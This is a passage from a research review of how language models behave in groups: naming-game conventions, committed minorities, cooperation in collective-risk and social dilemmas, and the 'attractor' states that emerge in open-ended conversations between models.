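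A model's questionnaire score should first predict its choices in several tasks that share little wording with the questionnaire. It should also predict those choices better than the average behaviour of other models does. If a DOSPERT score fails this second test, we have learned nothing specific to that model from the questionnaire.

Researchers also need an intervention before they can call the score an induced trait. The same change to the model should move both the score and the choices as expected, and by more than changes in random directions do. The effect should persist under new wording and after the researchers remove cues such as "choose a larger number". None of the studies above meets all these conditions. Sun and Zhang come closest to showing that a broad trait affects choices, but they tested one model without random controls and did not compare its choices with its questionnaire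 answers.

Until a score passes such tests, "self-reported risk-taking" is a more accurate name for it than "risk-taking". The models fine-tuned on risky choices would be good candidates for having a trait in the full sense, because training changed their choices and their self-descriptions followed. Researchers could train an open-weight model in this way and check whether a single direction now changed both the DOSPERT answers and the number of cards. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the cues in the wording, no direction did this reliably in the four models they steered.

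## Shared conventions in populations of models

Researchers use the *naming game* to study *conventions*, arbitrary patterns of behaviour that a group shares, such as greeting people with a handshake. Each partner in the game is a model, and its answer becomes part of the other's next prompt. In the games described so far, one model made every decision and its partner existed only in the prompt.

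In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025; preprint 2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of 24 agents play the game, with every agent in a population running the same model. The team tested three open-weight models (Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) and one closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

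For each interaction, a program draws two agents at random. Each agent picks a name from a fixed list, usually ten letters of the alphabet, without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Because the two always receive the same payoff, their interests do not conflict.

The agents differ only in their memories. Each agent's prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and lists the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt does not mention a population or the agent's changing partners. The agent has to state which name Player 1 should pick before it gives a reason, so the written reasoning cannot affect the choice.

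### A game by hand

The paper reports how often Llama 3.1 chose each of two letters, Q and M, after different histories. The table shows a game with four agents based on those figures, with each percentage giving the model's probability of making that choice after that history. With no history, the model chose each letter about half the time.

| Interaction | One agent | The other agent | Points for each |
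|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1, no history: Q | Agent 2, no history: M | −50 |
| 2 | Agent 3, no history: M | Agent 4, no history: M | +100 |
| 3 | Agent 1, failed with Q: M (95%) | Agent 3, matched on M: M (99%) | +100 |
| 4 | Agent 2, failed with M: Q (99.5%) | Agent 4, matched on M: M (99%) | −50 |
| 5 | Agent 1, failed with Q, then matched on M: M (nearly 100%) | Agent 2, failed with M, then with Q: M (85%) | +100 |

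Early in the game, an agent nearly always repeats a name that has just matched and switches to its partner's name after a failure. After five interactions, three of the four agents have just matched on M. Agent 4's last partner chose Q, so Agent 4 would probably try Q next (84%). The group has not yet settled on a name.

The team ran the game up to 40 times per model, with 24 agents choosing from ten letters. Each population ended up using a single letter. This took about 15 population rounds for every model except Llama 2, which was slower. A population round has as many interactions as there are agents, so 15 rounds are 360 interactions. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

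Even simple programs converge in the classical version of the game, so convergence by itself is not very surprising. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives a median of 2,076 interactions for those programs to converge. The language models that converged in that study were 2 to 28 times as fast.

### A preference that appears only with a history

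Some of the ten letters became the convention far more often than others, which would be unlikely if all were equally good. The favoured letters also differed between models. The simplest explanation is that each agent already prefers certain letters, so Flint Ashery and colleagues tested which letters agents chose when they had no history of play.

The researchers used a binomial test to check for a preference between two letters. A model with no preference would choose M an average of 5,000 times in 10,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times, 1.6 standard deviations above the average. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.116). The researchers count a model as biased only if p is below 0.05, so they treat Llama 3.1 as neutral.

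For ten letters, they used a chi-squared test, which compares how often the model chose each letter with the expected tenth of the total:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

A large total means the choices are too uneven to be due to chance. Llama 2 and Claude passed this test on the ten letters, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 failed because they already favoured some letters. All four models passed with Q and M, so that pair provides the clearest evidence for a collective preference.

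| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

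The hand-played game shows where Llama 3.1's preference for M comes from. In interaction 5, Agent 2 had failed with M and then with Q, and chose M with a probability of 85%. When the two letters were swapped throughout the game, so that Agent 2 had failed with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. Differences like this accumulate as more agents match on M and then repeat it.

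The result is weaker for some models and letters than for others. Claude's 26 to 14 split isn't evidence of a preference by the researchers' 5% threshold, because an even contest would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. In a test of four pairs of names with Llama 3, three pairs had the same winner in all 40 runs, but in the fourth, F beat J only 24 times. Llama 3 passed the test for neutrality after choosing M in 48.7% of 5,000 first choices, but the same share of 10,000 would have failed, so passing doesn't show that a model is neutral.

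The researchers call an individual agent unbiased if it has no preference before its first interaction. But a single model also reacts unevenly to a history of Q and M, and they measured this by questioning a single model. The collective preference is therefore new only compared with the first choice. It is still hard to predict from single answers, because it depends on which histories occur during play. For Llama 3.1, the average choice after one interaction leaned slightly toward Q, although the population later settled on M.

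Because the weights are public, the team could test the base version of Llama 3.1, using two random strings in place of letters. They picked a pair for which the model had almost no initial preference. After one interaction, it gave one string an average probability of 63%, so instruction training is not the only source of such preferences. However, the base model did not reliably repeat what had worked, since after a match on the less favoured string it gave that string a probability of only 47%. The test shows that the model reacts unevenly to past interactions, but not that a population of base models would agree on a name.

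### Committed minorities

To test how stable a convention is, the researchers started with a population whose memories contained only one letter. They then added *committed* agents, which always chose the other letter. The *critical mass*, shown in the last two columns of the table above, is the smallest number of committed agents that converts everyone else.

The less favoured letter was easier to overturn in all three Llama models. In Llama 3.1, overturning Q took no committed agents, because a population that started on Q drifted to M by itself. In Llama 2, overturning M took 16 committed agents out of 24, which is a majority. In Claude, overturning either letter took five committed agents, which fits its weak preference between them.

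A comparable experiment with people found a critical mass of 25%, but the table does not support a single figure for language models. It also can't be used to rank the models reliably, because the Llama 3 population had 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, and the researchers ran each of its tests only three times, compared with ten for the others. In a population of 24, each extra agent also adds four percentage points. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the critical mass approaches a fixed share as the population grows, so larger populations should give more reliable figures.

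In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, models also differed in the share of committed agents needed to tip the population. Two models tipped at 20%, five needed at least 30%, and two did not tip at any share tested.

### Populations of thousands

Running thousands of copies of a large model would take a lot of computation. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) avoided this by reading the model's answer probabilities for every possible history and storing them in a table. Each simulated agent then draws a word at random using the probabilities stored for its history.

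This is possible because the number of histories is limited. With two words, an interaction has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to H interactions has

(4^(H+1) − 1) / 3

possible states. For H = 1 this gives five, the empty memory and four outcomes. For H = 5 it gives 1,365. The team built such tables for Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, running 4-bit copies of these open-weight models on their own hardware. They also managed it for the closed GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, since the method needs the probabilities of only two words. Simulations with the tables closely matched populations of live models.

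The simulations used 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". Interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's first preference, or create one where there was none. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". QwQ and Phi populations usually settled on "her", and Llama and GPT-4o populations on "his", although the four models' first choices were nearly the same.

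Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which word becomes the convention. Above a certain size, populations that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation for x_k, the share of agents whose memory is in state k:

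dx_k/dt = −x_k + sum over i and j of x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave state k after a new interaction. The second counts arrivals, where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after meeting one in state j. A convention is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. In Llama populations, agreement on either "less" or "more" was unstable, which explains why large populations never settled on either word.

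### Memory and networks

In all of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead placed 16 agents on fixed networks where each agent had three neighbours. Four networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which the paper calls centralised, had longer paths, and most of their agents belonged to tight clusters. Agents remembered two, five or ten interactions and chose from ten letters. The study had 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each.

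| Network | Memory | Matches at the end | Interactions until the run settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 5 | 91.5% | 482 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 5 | 90.6% | 284 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if several were still in use. Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks but sped it up in centralised ones. This is probably because agents in a cluster keep meeting the same neighbours, so a long memory fills with the cluster's own letter and each cluster quickly fixes on a different one. Agents that bridged two clusters matched less often, especially with longer memories. A population can therefore have a high rate of matching and still be divided.

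The agents' choices fitted a rule called fictitious play, in which a player expects partners to behave as they did recently. Suppose a match earns 100 points, a mismatch loses 50, and three of the last five partners chose M while two chose Q. Then M is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 points on average, and Q is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, so the player chooses M. This rule predicted choices better than one based on the points the agent had earned from each letter.

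All 432 runs used a closed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of its histories to GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which made the same choice about 95% of the time. This suggests that single choices don't depend much on which of these models is used, but small differences between choices can change what a whole population does, as the contest between Q and M shows. The study also had no fully mixed population for comparison, so it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the networks rather than from Gemini.

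In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored probabilities from the four earlier models to compare simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached consensus in every run on every network, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on each network. Both exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. Agents converged up to 12 times more slowly when each had only four neighbours.

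Large mixed populations of Llama agents could not reach consensus on two word pairs, one of which was "young" and "old". On networks where most agents had about four neighbours, they always reached consensus on this pair. They never did when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, so the agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly.

These results look more favourable to consensus than those from the 16-agent networks. Clustering may explain the difference, because Passaro and colleagues connected agents at random, which creates few tight clusters in a large network. Their agents also chose between two words instead of ten.

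The critical mass changed more. The table shows the median share of committed agents needed when they were placed at random in a population of 10,000.

| Model | Favoured word, fully mixed | Favoured word, four neighbours each | Other word, fully mixed | Other word, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
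| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The favoured word was still generally harder to overturn. Most conventions were easier to overturn on sparse networks, although Llama's favoured words were harder. The position of the committed agents had an even larger effect. On a network with a few highly connected agents, the median critical mass was about 3% when the committed agents were the most connected, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected.

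When a population is not fully mixed, agents usually still converge on a convention, but they can fail to do so where they form tight clusters. The collective preference mostly persists, as does the possibility of a minority takeover. A critical mass measured in a fully mixed population does not apply to these populations.

### Whether models already know the game

Models may have been trained on the large scientific literature about the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply reproduce what they learned about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and wrote that a player should repeat a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge.

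Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which would make later agreement trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends this rule as a standard part of the naming game. The stored-probability simulations provide a better answer, because their populations still converge even though agents keep both words available and add each interaction to their memory.

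On training data, the reply points out that the models believe they have one partner. The team asked several models whether they were playing with a single player or a population, and all answered a single player. If agents stuck rigidly to their first successful name, as the models recommend, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree. The reply also argues that knowledge of coordination games cannot explain why M beats Q, or why a committed minority can overturn a convention.

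The argument about M and Q is convincing, since no textbook gives a reason to prefer either letter. The argument about minorities is less convincing, because a model that has learned from textbooks to match its partner would also switch when enough partners used a new name. Convergence needs only the habit of repeating successes and copying partners after failures, which a model could get from its training or work out from the prompt. A model's ability to recognise a game when asked also doesn't show that this recognition guides its choices. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game or looking inside the model for signs of recognition, and the second requires open weights.

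### List order, letters and identical copies

Models often favour the first option in a list. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, six models reached a convention by the earliest point the test could detect. For the five with complete records, the agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 interactions. Agents can agree this way without negotiating, but only if they see the list in the same order. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list separately for each agent in each interaction, so list order can't explain their results.

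When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet as a name, they overwhelmingly started with A, and the population always settled on it. Random strings that agents are nearly equally likely to choose at the start avoid this problem, but populations still developed a preference between them. That preference probably also comes from the strings, because the model can respond differently to each one once it appears in the history. Such preferences seem general, but we can learn little from which name wins beyond how the model responds to particular tokens.

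Open weights also give access to each agent's scores for all the allowed names, which *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) records along with the name the agent picks. Two agents may both choose M with very different probabilities, and the one with the lower probability should switch to another name more easily.

The last objection is that 24 copies of one model are unlike a human group. People bring different habits to a group, and their quirks may partly cancel out. Copies share every quirk, so a slight bias toward one of two letters pushes the whole population the same way. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about human groups, but they are relevant to systems that run many copies of one model. A mixed population would be easy to simulate from the stored probabilities. Researchers could give half the agents the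 table of probabilities from Llama, whose populations settle on "his", and half the table from QwQ, whose populations settle on "her". Varying the proportions would show how many agents of one model are needed to set the convention for the whole population.

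## Cooperation in groups of models facing a shared risk

Two agents in the naming game always receive the same payoff, so their interests never conflict. In a *social dilemma*, each player can gain by leaving the effort to others, but everyone does badly if they all do this. One example is the *collective-risk game*, which researchers introduced in 2008 to study why groups fail to prevent dangerous climate change.

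Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool, then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability the players know in advance.

An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. A player who gives 20 in a successful group keeps the other 20. A player who gives nothing in a group that misses the target keeps 40 if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so the average payoff is:

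40 × (1 − risk)

This is 4 units at a 90% risk and 36 at a 10% risk. The two plans are equally good at a 50% risk. The group does best by giving exactly 120 at higher risks and nothing at lower risks.

However, giving 20 is worthwhile only if the others give enough for the group to reach the target. One player can give at most 40, so if the other five give nothing, the group misses the target and any contribution is wasted. Even at a 90% risk, a group in which nobody gives is stable, because no player can gain by giving alone.

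### Nearly the same contribution at every risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran this game with four closed models and one open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. In the main experiment, six copies of one model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0% to 100%. The table shows how much each player gave on average at three of those levels, and how often the groups reached the target across all 11 levels.

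| Model | 0% risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% |

Four of the models contributed about an equal share of the target at every risk level above zero. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

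A strong dislike of risk could explain giving 20 at a 10% risk, since a cautious player may prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40. It cannot explain why four of the five models still gave money at zero risk, where a contribution costs the player and helps nobody.

The success rates don't show two wasteful patterns in how players contributed. Groups of Qwen3-235B usually had 108 units in the pool after nine rounds and would have reached the target of 120 if each player had given 2 more, but 95% of the players gave nothing in the last round. Groups of Grok 4.20 typically reached the target by about the seventh round, and then each player gave another 13 units for no benefit.

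The standard prompt calls the pool a "climate account", says the group "must" reach the target and twice hints at an equal split, but it never states what the player should try to achieve. Removing the hints did not reduce any model's contributions, and Qwen3-235B's rose from 18.4 to 34.7. Most models also still contributed at zero risk when neutral wording replaced the moral and climate language.

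Stating a goal had a larger effect. When the prompt added that only the player's own final cash mattered, contributions at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 for Claude, from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 18.0 to 4.8 for Qwen. But Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 at a 10% risk. With this goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk (7.7) to giving the equal share at high risk (20.1). Huynh and colleagues tested one wording of the selfish goal and no group goal, so the drop may come from having any explicit goal or from this particular one.

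In separate calls, the models were asked whether giving 2 every round or giving nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, yet their contributions stayed almost the same. A very cautious player could do this without contradicting itself, since the plan that earns more on average is not always the safer one. Even so, the results show that a model's correct answer about a game does not predict how it will play.

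### Why copies of one model are not enough

Suppose six copies of a model each give 2 units in every round. They may be following a fixed rule to give 2, or they may start with 2 and then match the average of the others. Both rules produce the same contributions, because each copy only ever sees partners that give 2. A researcher has to give the model partners that contribute a different amount to tell the rules apart.

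Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted players that followed simple rules, and did not tell the model that the others were scripted. The table compares the two invented rules with the models' average total contributions over five risk levels from 10% to 90%.

| Player | With copies of itself | With partners who always give 0 | With partners who always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: always give 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
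| Rule: give 2, then match the others | 20 | 2 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Neither rule describes the models well. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less both to partners who never gave and to partners who gave the maximum, while Qwen gave more to partners who never gave. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and risk level explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with partner type. The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is a little too strong, because most of the models adapted to their partners, though not to the risk.

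The models did not adapt in the way that would have earned them the most. With either type of partner in the table, the best total contribution is zero, because the model's contributions don't affect whether the group reaches the target. A model that doesn't know its partners are scripted might reasonably give for a few rounds to see how they respond, but giving after the outcome is certain is harder to justify. If the model has given 2 in each of six rounds and its partners have given nothing, the pool holds 12. Even if all six players gave the maximum of 4 in each of the remaining four rounds, they would add only 96, and the total of 108 would miss the target. After that point, Qwen and Grok gave another 12.1 and 11.1 units on average, while the other models gave at most 0.2.

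The prompt lists past contributions but not the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the waste once a pool has passed 120. They are unlikely to explain why, in the last round, Qwen stopped giving about as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't.

Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. An exact equal split leaves no margin if one player stops contributing early. Qwen still did better than its partners, because group members who give less have a higher expected payoff unless missing the target makes catastrophe certain. Qwen therefore became the most common model in a simulation where agents in a single group of six copied whichever model earned more. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared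 with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents with randomly mixed groups, the same process favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

The researchers needed only the models' text output for all of this and ran Qwen through the same hosted service as the closed models. Because Qwen's weights are public, they could also read the probabilities it assigns to 0, 2 and 4 at each risk level, which might reveal a response to risk too small to show up in ten games.

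### A group total that looks human

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with people by rerunning a large human experiment with nine open-weight models on local machines. Each player was placed in a network and made one choice per round, to cooperate or defect with all its neighbours.

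Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 units each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10, and every other combination earns the player nothing. A player with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, earns 21 by cooperating and 30 by defecting. The prompt labelled the choices green and brown to make the game harder to recognise, described the neighbours as human, and gave the model the goal of maximising its own earnings.

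Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation in a first test, so the researchers used it for most of the remaining work. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and reached similar levels on a regular and an irregular network. But because they chose Llama 4 for its similarity to people, its agreement with human behaviour on the regular network is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

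A group of agents can match the average cooperation rate of a human group even if no individual agent behaves like a person. Suppose four people cooperate in 80%, 60%, 20% and 0% of rounds, and four agents each cooperate in 40%. Both groups average 40%, but the agents don't differ from one another. The table gives the actual averages and the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, which measures how much the members of a group vary.

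| Network | People: average | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Regular, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The averages differ from the human ones by about four to nine percentage points, a fairly loose match. The agents varied far less than people, except on the irregular network with fixed neighbours. Some of the variation there may come from the agents' positions, because an agent with two neighbours and one with 16 face different situations throughout the game. Qwen3 32B also varied less than people, and giving Llama 4 a simple background, such as being a student, made little difference.

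The agents also followed different decision rules from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how likely players were to cooperate after different shares of their neighbours had done so, separately for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. In people, both relationships were close to linear. Llama 4's responses were often steeper, and on the regular network with fixed neighbours, its response after defecting sloped in the opposite direction to people's. After cooperating, its probability of cooperating again typically differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced this difference to about 26 points, so a lack of randomness does not fully explain it.

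A simulation that matches only the average level of cooperation may be enough for a rough forecast of total cooperation in a very similar experiment. To predict what would happen if some players became more generous, the simulation must also reproduce the players' decision rule, because that rule determines how their neighbours respond.

### Why other models defect

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite of the collective-risk result. They had six models, including the open-weight Qwen3-30B, play four social dilemmas once each, and told each model to maximise its own points. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner earns nothing. The newer models defected in nearly every case. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth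 of the time in the public goods game.

Differences in payoffs explain part of the conflict. Defecting in this prisoner's dilemma earns an extra point whatever the partner does. In the collective-risk game at 90% risk, if the other five players give 20 each, a selfish player should also give 20, because that leaves 20, while giving nothing leaves 4 on average. A purely selfish model could therefore defect in the first game and give its share in the second.

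The results do conflict at zero risk, where a selfish player has no more reason to give than to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the conflict. *CoopEval* gives models a selfish goal, which the standard collective-risk prompt does not. When Huynh and colleagues added a selfish goal to that prompt, most of the giving at zero risk stopped, although Grok still gave 36.7 units.

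Caution might explain why Claude and Gemini kept giving 20 at a 10% risk, which the goal does not explain. A player can't lose by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but may lose everything by giving nothing in the collective-risk game. A selfish player who strongly dislikes risk would therefore defect in the first game and contribute in the second.

The same models can also look selfish or cooperative depending on the rules around the game. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models in *CoopEval* averaged 0.07 in games played once. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, the average rose to 0.59. It reached 0.70 when players could let a mediator choose for them, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another for certain moves. But when partners changed every round and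 players saw each other's past behaviour, it was only 0.23 to 0.32, depending on how much of that history they saw.

Repetition may also explain why Llama 4 cooperated in the networked dilemma despite being told to maximise its earnings. Two other features of that experiment could have helped. An agent loses nothing by cooperating when all its neighbours defect, because both choices then earn zero. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also report that telling agents their neighbours were human substantially affected their behaviour. Agents in a game with other models may not receive any such cue.

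### Model families and altered models

The studies also used different models, and models from different developers can behave very differently in the same game. In the networked dilemma, cooperation differed clearly between the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families, and Qwen3 32B cooperated most. But the experiment included only one Qwen and one SmolLM model, so it can't separate the effect of a model's family from that of its size or age.

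Because the weights are public, the comparison could include versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other people had edited to weaken the trained tendency to refuse requests. Both edited models cooperated at different levels from their originals, so an edit aimed at refusals can also affect behaviour in a game that involves no harmful requests. The edited 70B model was also a 4-bit copy, so quantization may have contributed to its difference if the original ran at another precision.

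The ranking of the nine models is less certain because the program recorded a model as cooperating if it failed ten times to give a readable answer. The researchers report that this did not happen with Llama 4, but they do not rule it out for the other models, so a weak model could look cooperative because it formatted its answers badly.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found large differences between models in a fishing game. The agents did not know how their actions translated into payoffs. They started with either an altruistic norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. They could also punish one another and vote on a shared rule.

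If 50 fish remained in a lake that could hold 100, 15 would be added in the rich environment and 5 in the harsh one. In the rich environment, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often survived close to the limit of 50 rounds, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival, compared with 2% for the share of agents that started with an altruistic norm. In the harsh environment, the choice of model explained only 6%. Larger models survived longer there with altruistic norms, but smaller ones collapsed early with either kind of norm.

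Gupta and colleagues also report that models from the same developer cluster together in how similar the agents' norms were within a group. The norms of Llama agents varied most, those of the two OpenAI models were more alike, and those of Claude Sonnet 4 were among the most uniform. This similarity does not measure cooperation, because agents can agree closely on a norm that leads them to overfish. The evidence for a general family effect is also thin, because only two of the five developers supplied more than one of the seven models.

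Comparing studies also gives reason to doubt that whole model families are altruistic or selfish. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), 225 agents were told to consider both their own benefit and everyone's when choosing among nine neighbourhoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models mostly favoured the group, while o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B mostly favoured themselves. Yet Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time in *CoopEval*, with or without reasoning first, and Qwen3 32B was the most cooperative model in the networked dilemma.

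The table sets out how far the designs differ.

| Study | Goal in the prompt | Number of rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues, standard prompt | None stated | 10 | Four of five models give about an equal share at every positive risk |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Maximise own earnings | Many, with an unknown end | Llama 4 cooperates 24% to 36% of the time |
| Tewolde and colleagues, unmodified games | Maximise own points | 1 | Almost none, except by GPT-4o |
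| Gupta and colleagues | Altruistic or selfish starting norm, with payoffs hidden | Up to 50 | Survival differs widely between models |
| Li and colleagues | Consider own and total benefit | Until nearly all agents stop moving | Differs between models |

No two rows differ in only one respect, so the effect of each difference cannot be separated using the published results. Researchers could measure these effects by having the same downloaded models play both the prisoner's dilemma and the collective-risk game, with and without a stated selfish goal, for one round and for ten, giving eight conditions per model. Testing at least two model sizes from each family, with both scripted partners and copies of the same model, would show whether a family has a cooperative tendency that persists across games.

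## Open-ended conversations between models

Researchers can connect two models without giving them a task and let each reply to the other. Anthropic did this with pairs of copies of its closed model Claude Opus 4 and described the results in the model's 2025 system card, a public report on its testing. The copies received openings such as "You have complete freedom" and talked for 30 turns. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji (2,725 spirals in one transcript) or empty messages.

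Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, which gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. When the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching this state. Reaching it therefore seems to depend partly on making the models continue after they would have stopped.

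### What counts as an attractor

In mathematics, an *attractor* is a state or set of states that a system moves toward from many starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there after a small push. If conversations have an attractor, different topics should lead to similar behaviour, repeated runs should end in similar states, and a small interruption should not divert the conversation for long.

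In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon GO. A model debated either a copy of itself (*self-play*) or a different model (*mixed-play*). The system prompt placed both agents in an online discussion forum and gave one reasons to support a position and the other reasons to oppose it.

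The researchers tracked each conversation with a separate language model that turns a text into 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic, which leaves mainly differences in how the models discuss it. The resulting numbers for the last reply are the conversation's *endpoint*. Unlike the activations used to measure persona drift with users, these numbers come from the finished text, so the method works equally well for closed models.

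The self-play conversations started close together and gradually separated by model. To test whether the endpoints formed distinct regions, Ko and Geiping calculated this score for each model:

separation = average squared distance to the nearest rival's endpoints / average squared distance from the model's endpoints to their own centre

The study treats a score above 1 as evidence of a separate region. All eight models in this part of the study exceeded 1, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08.

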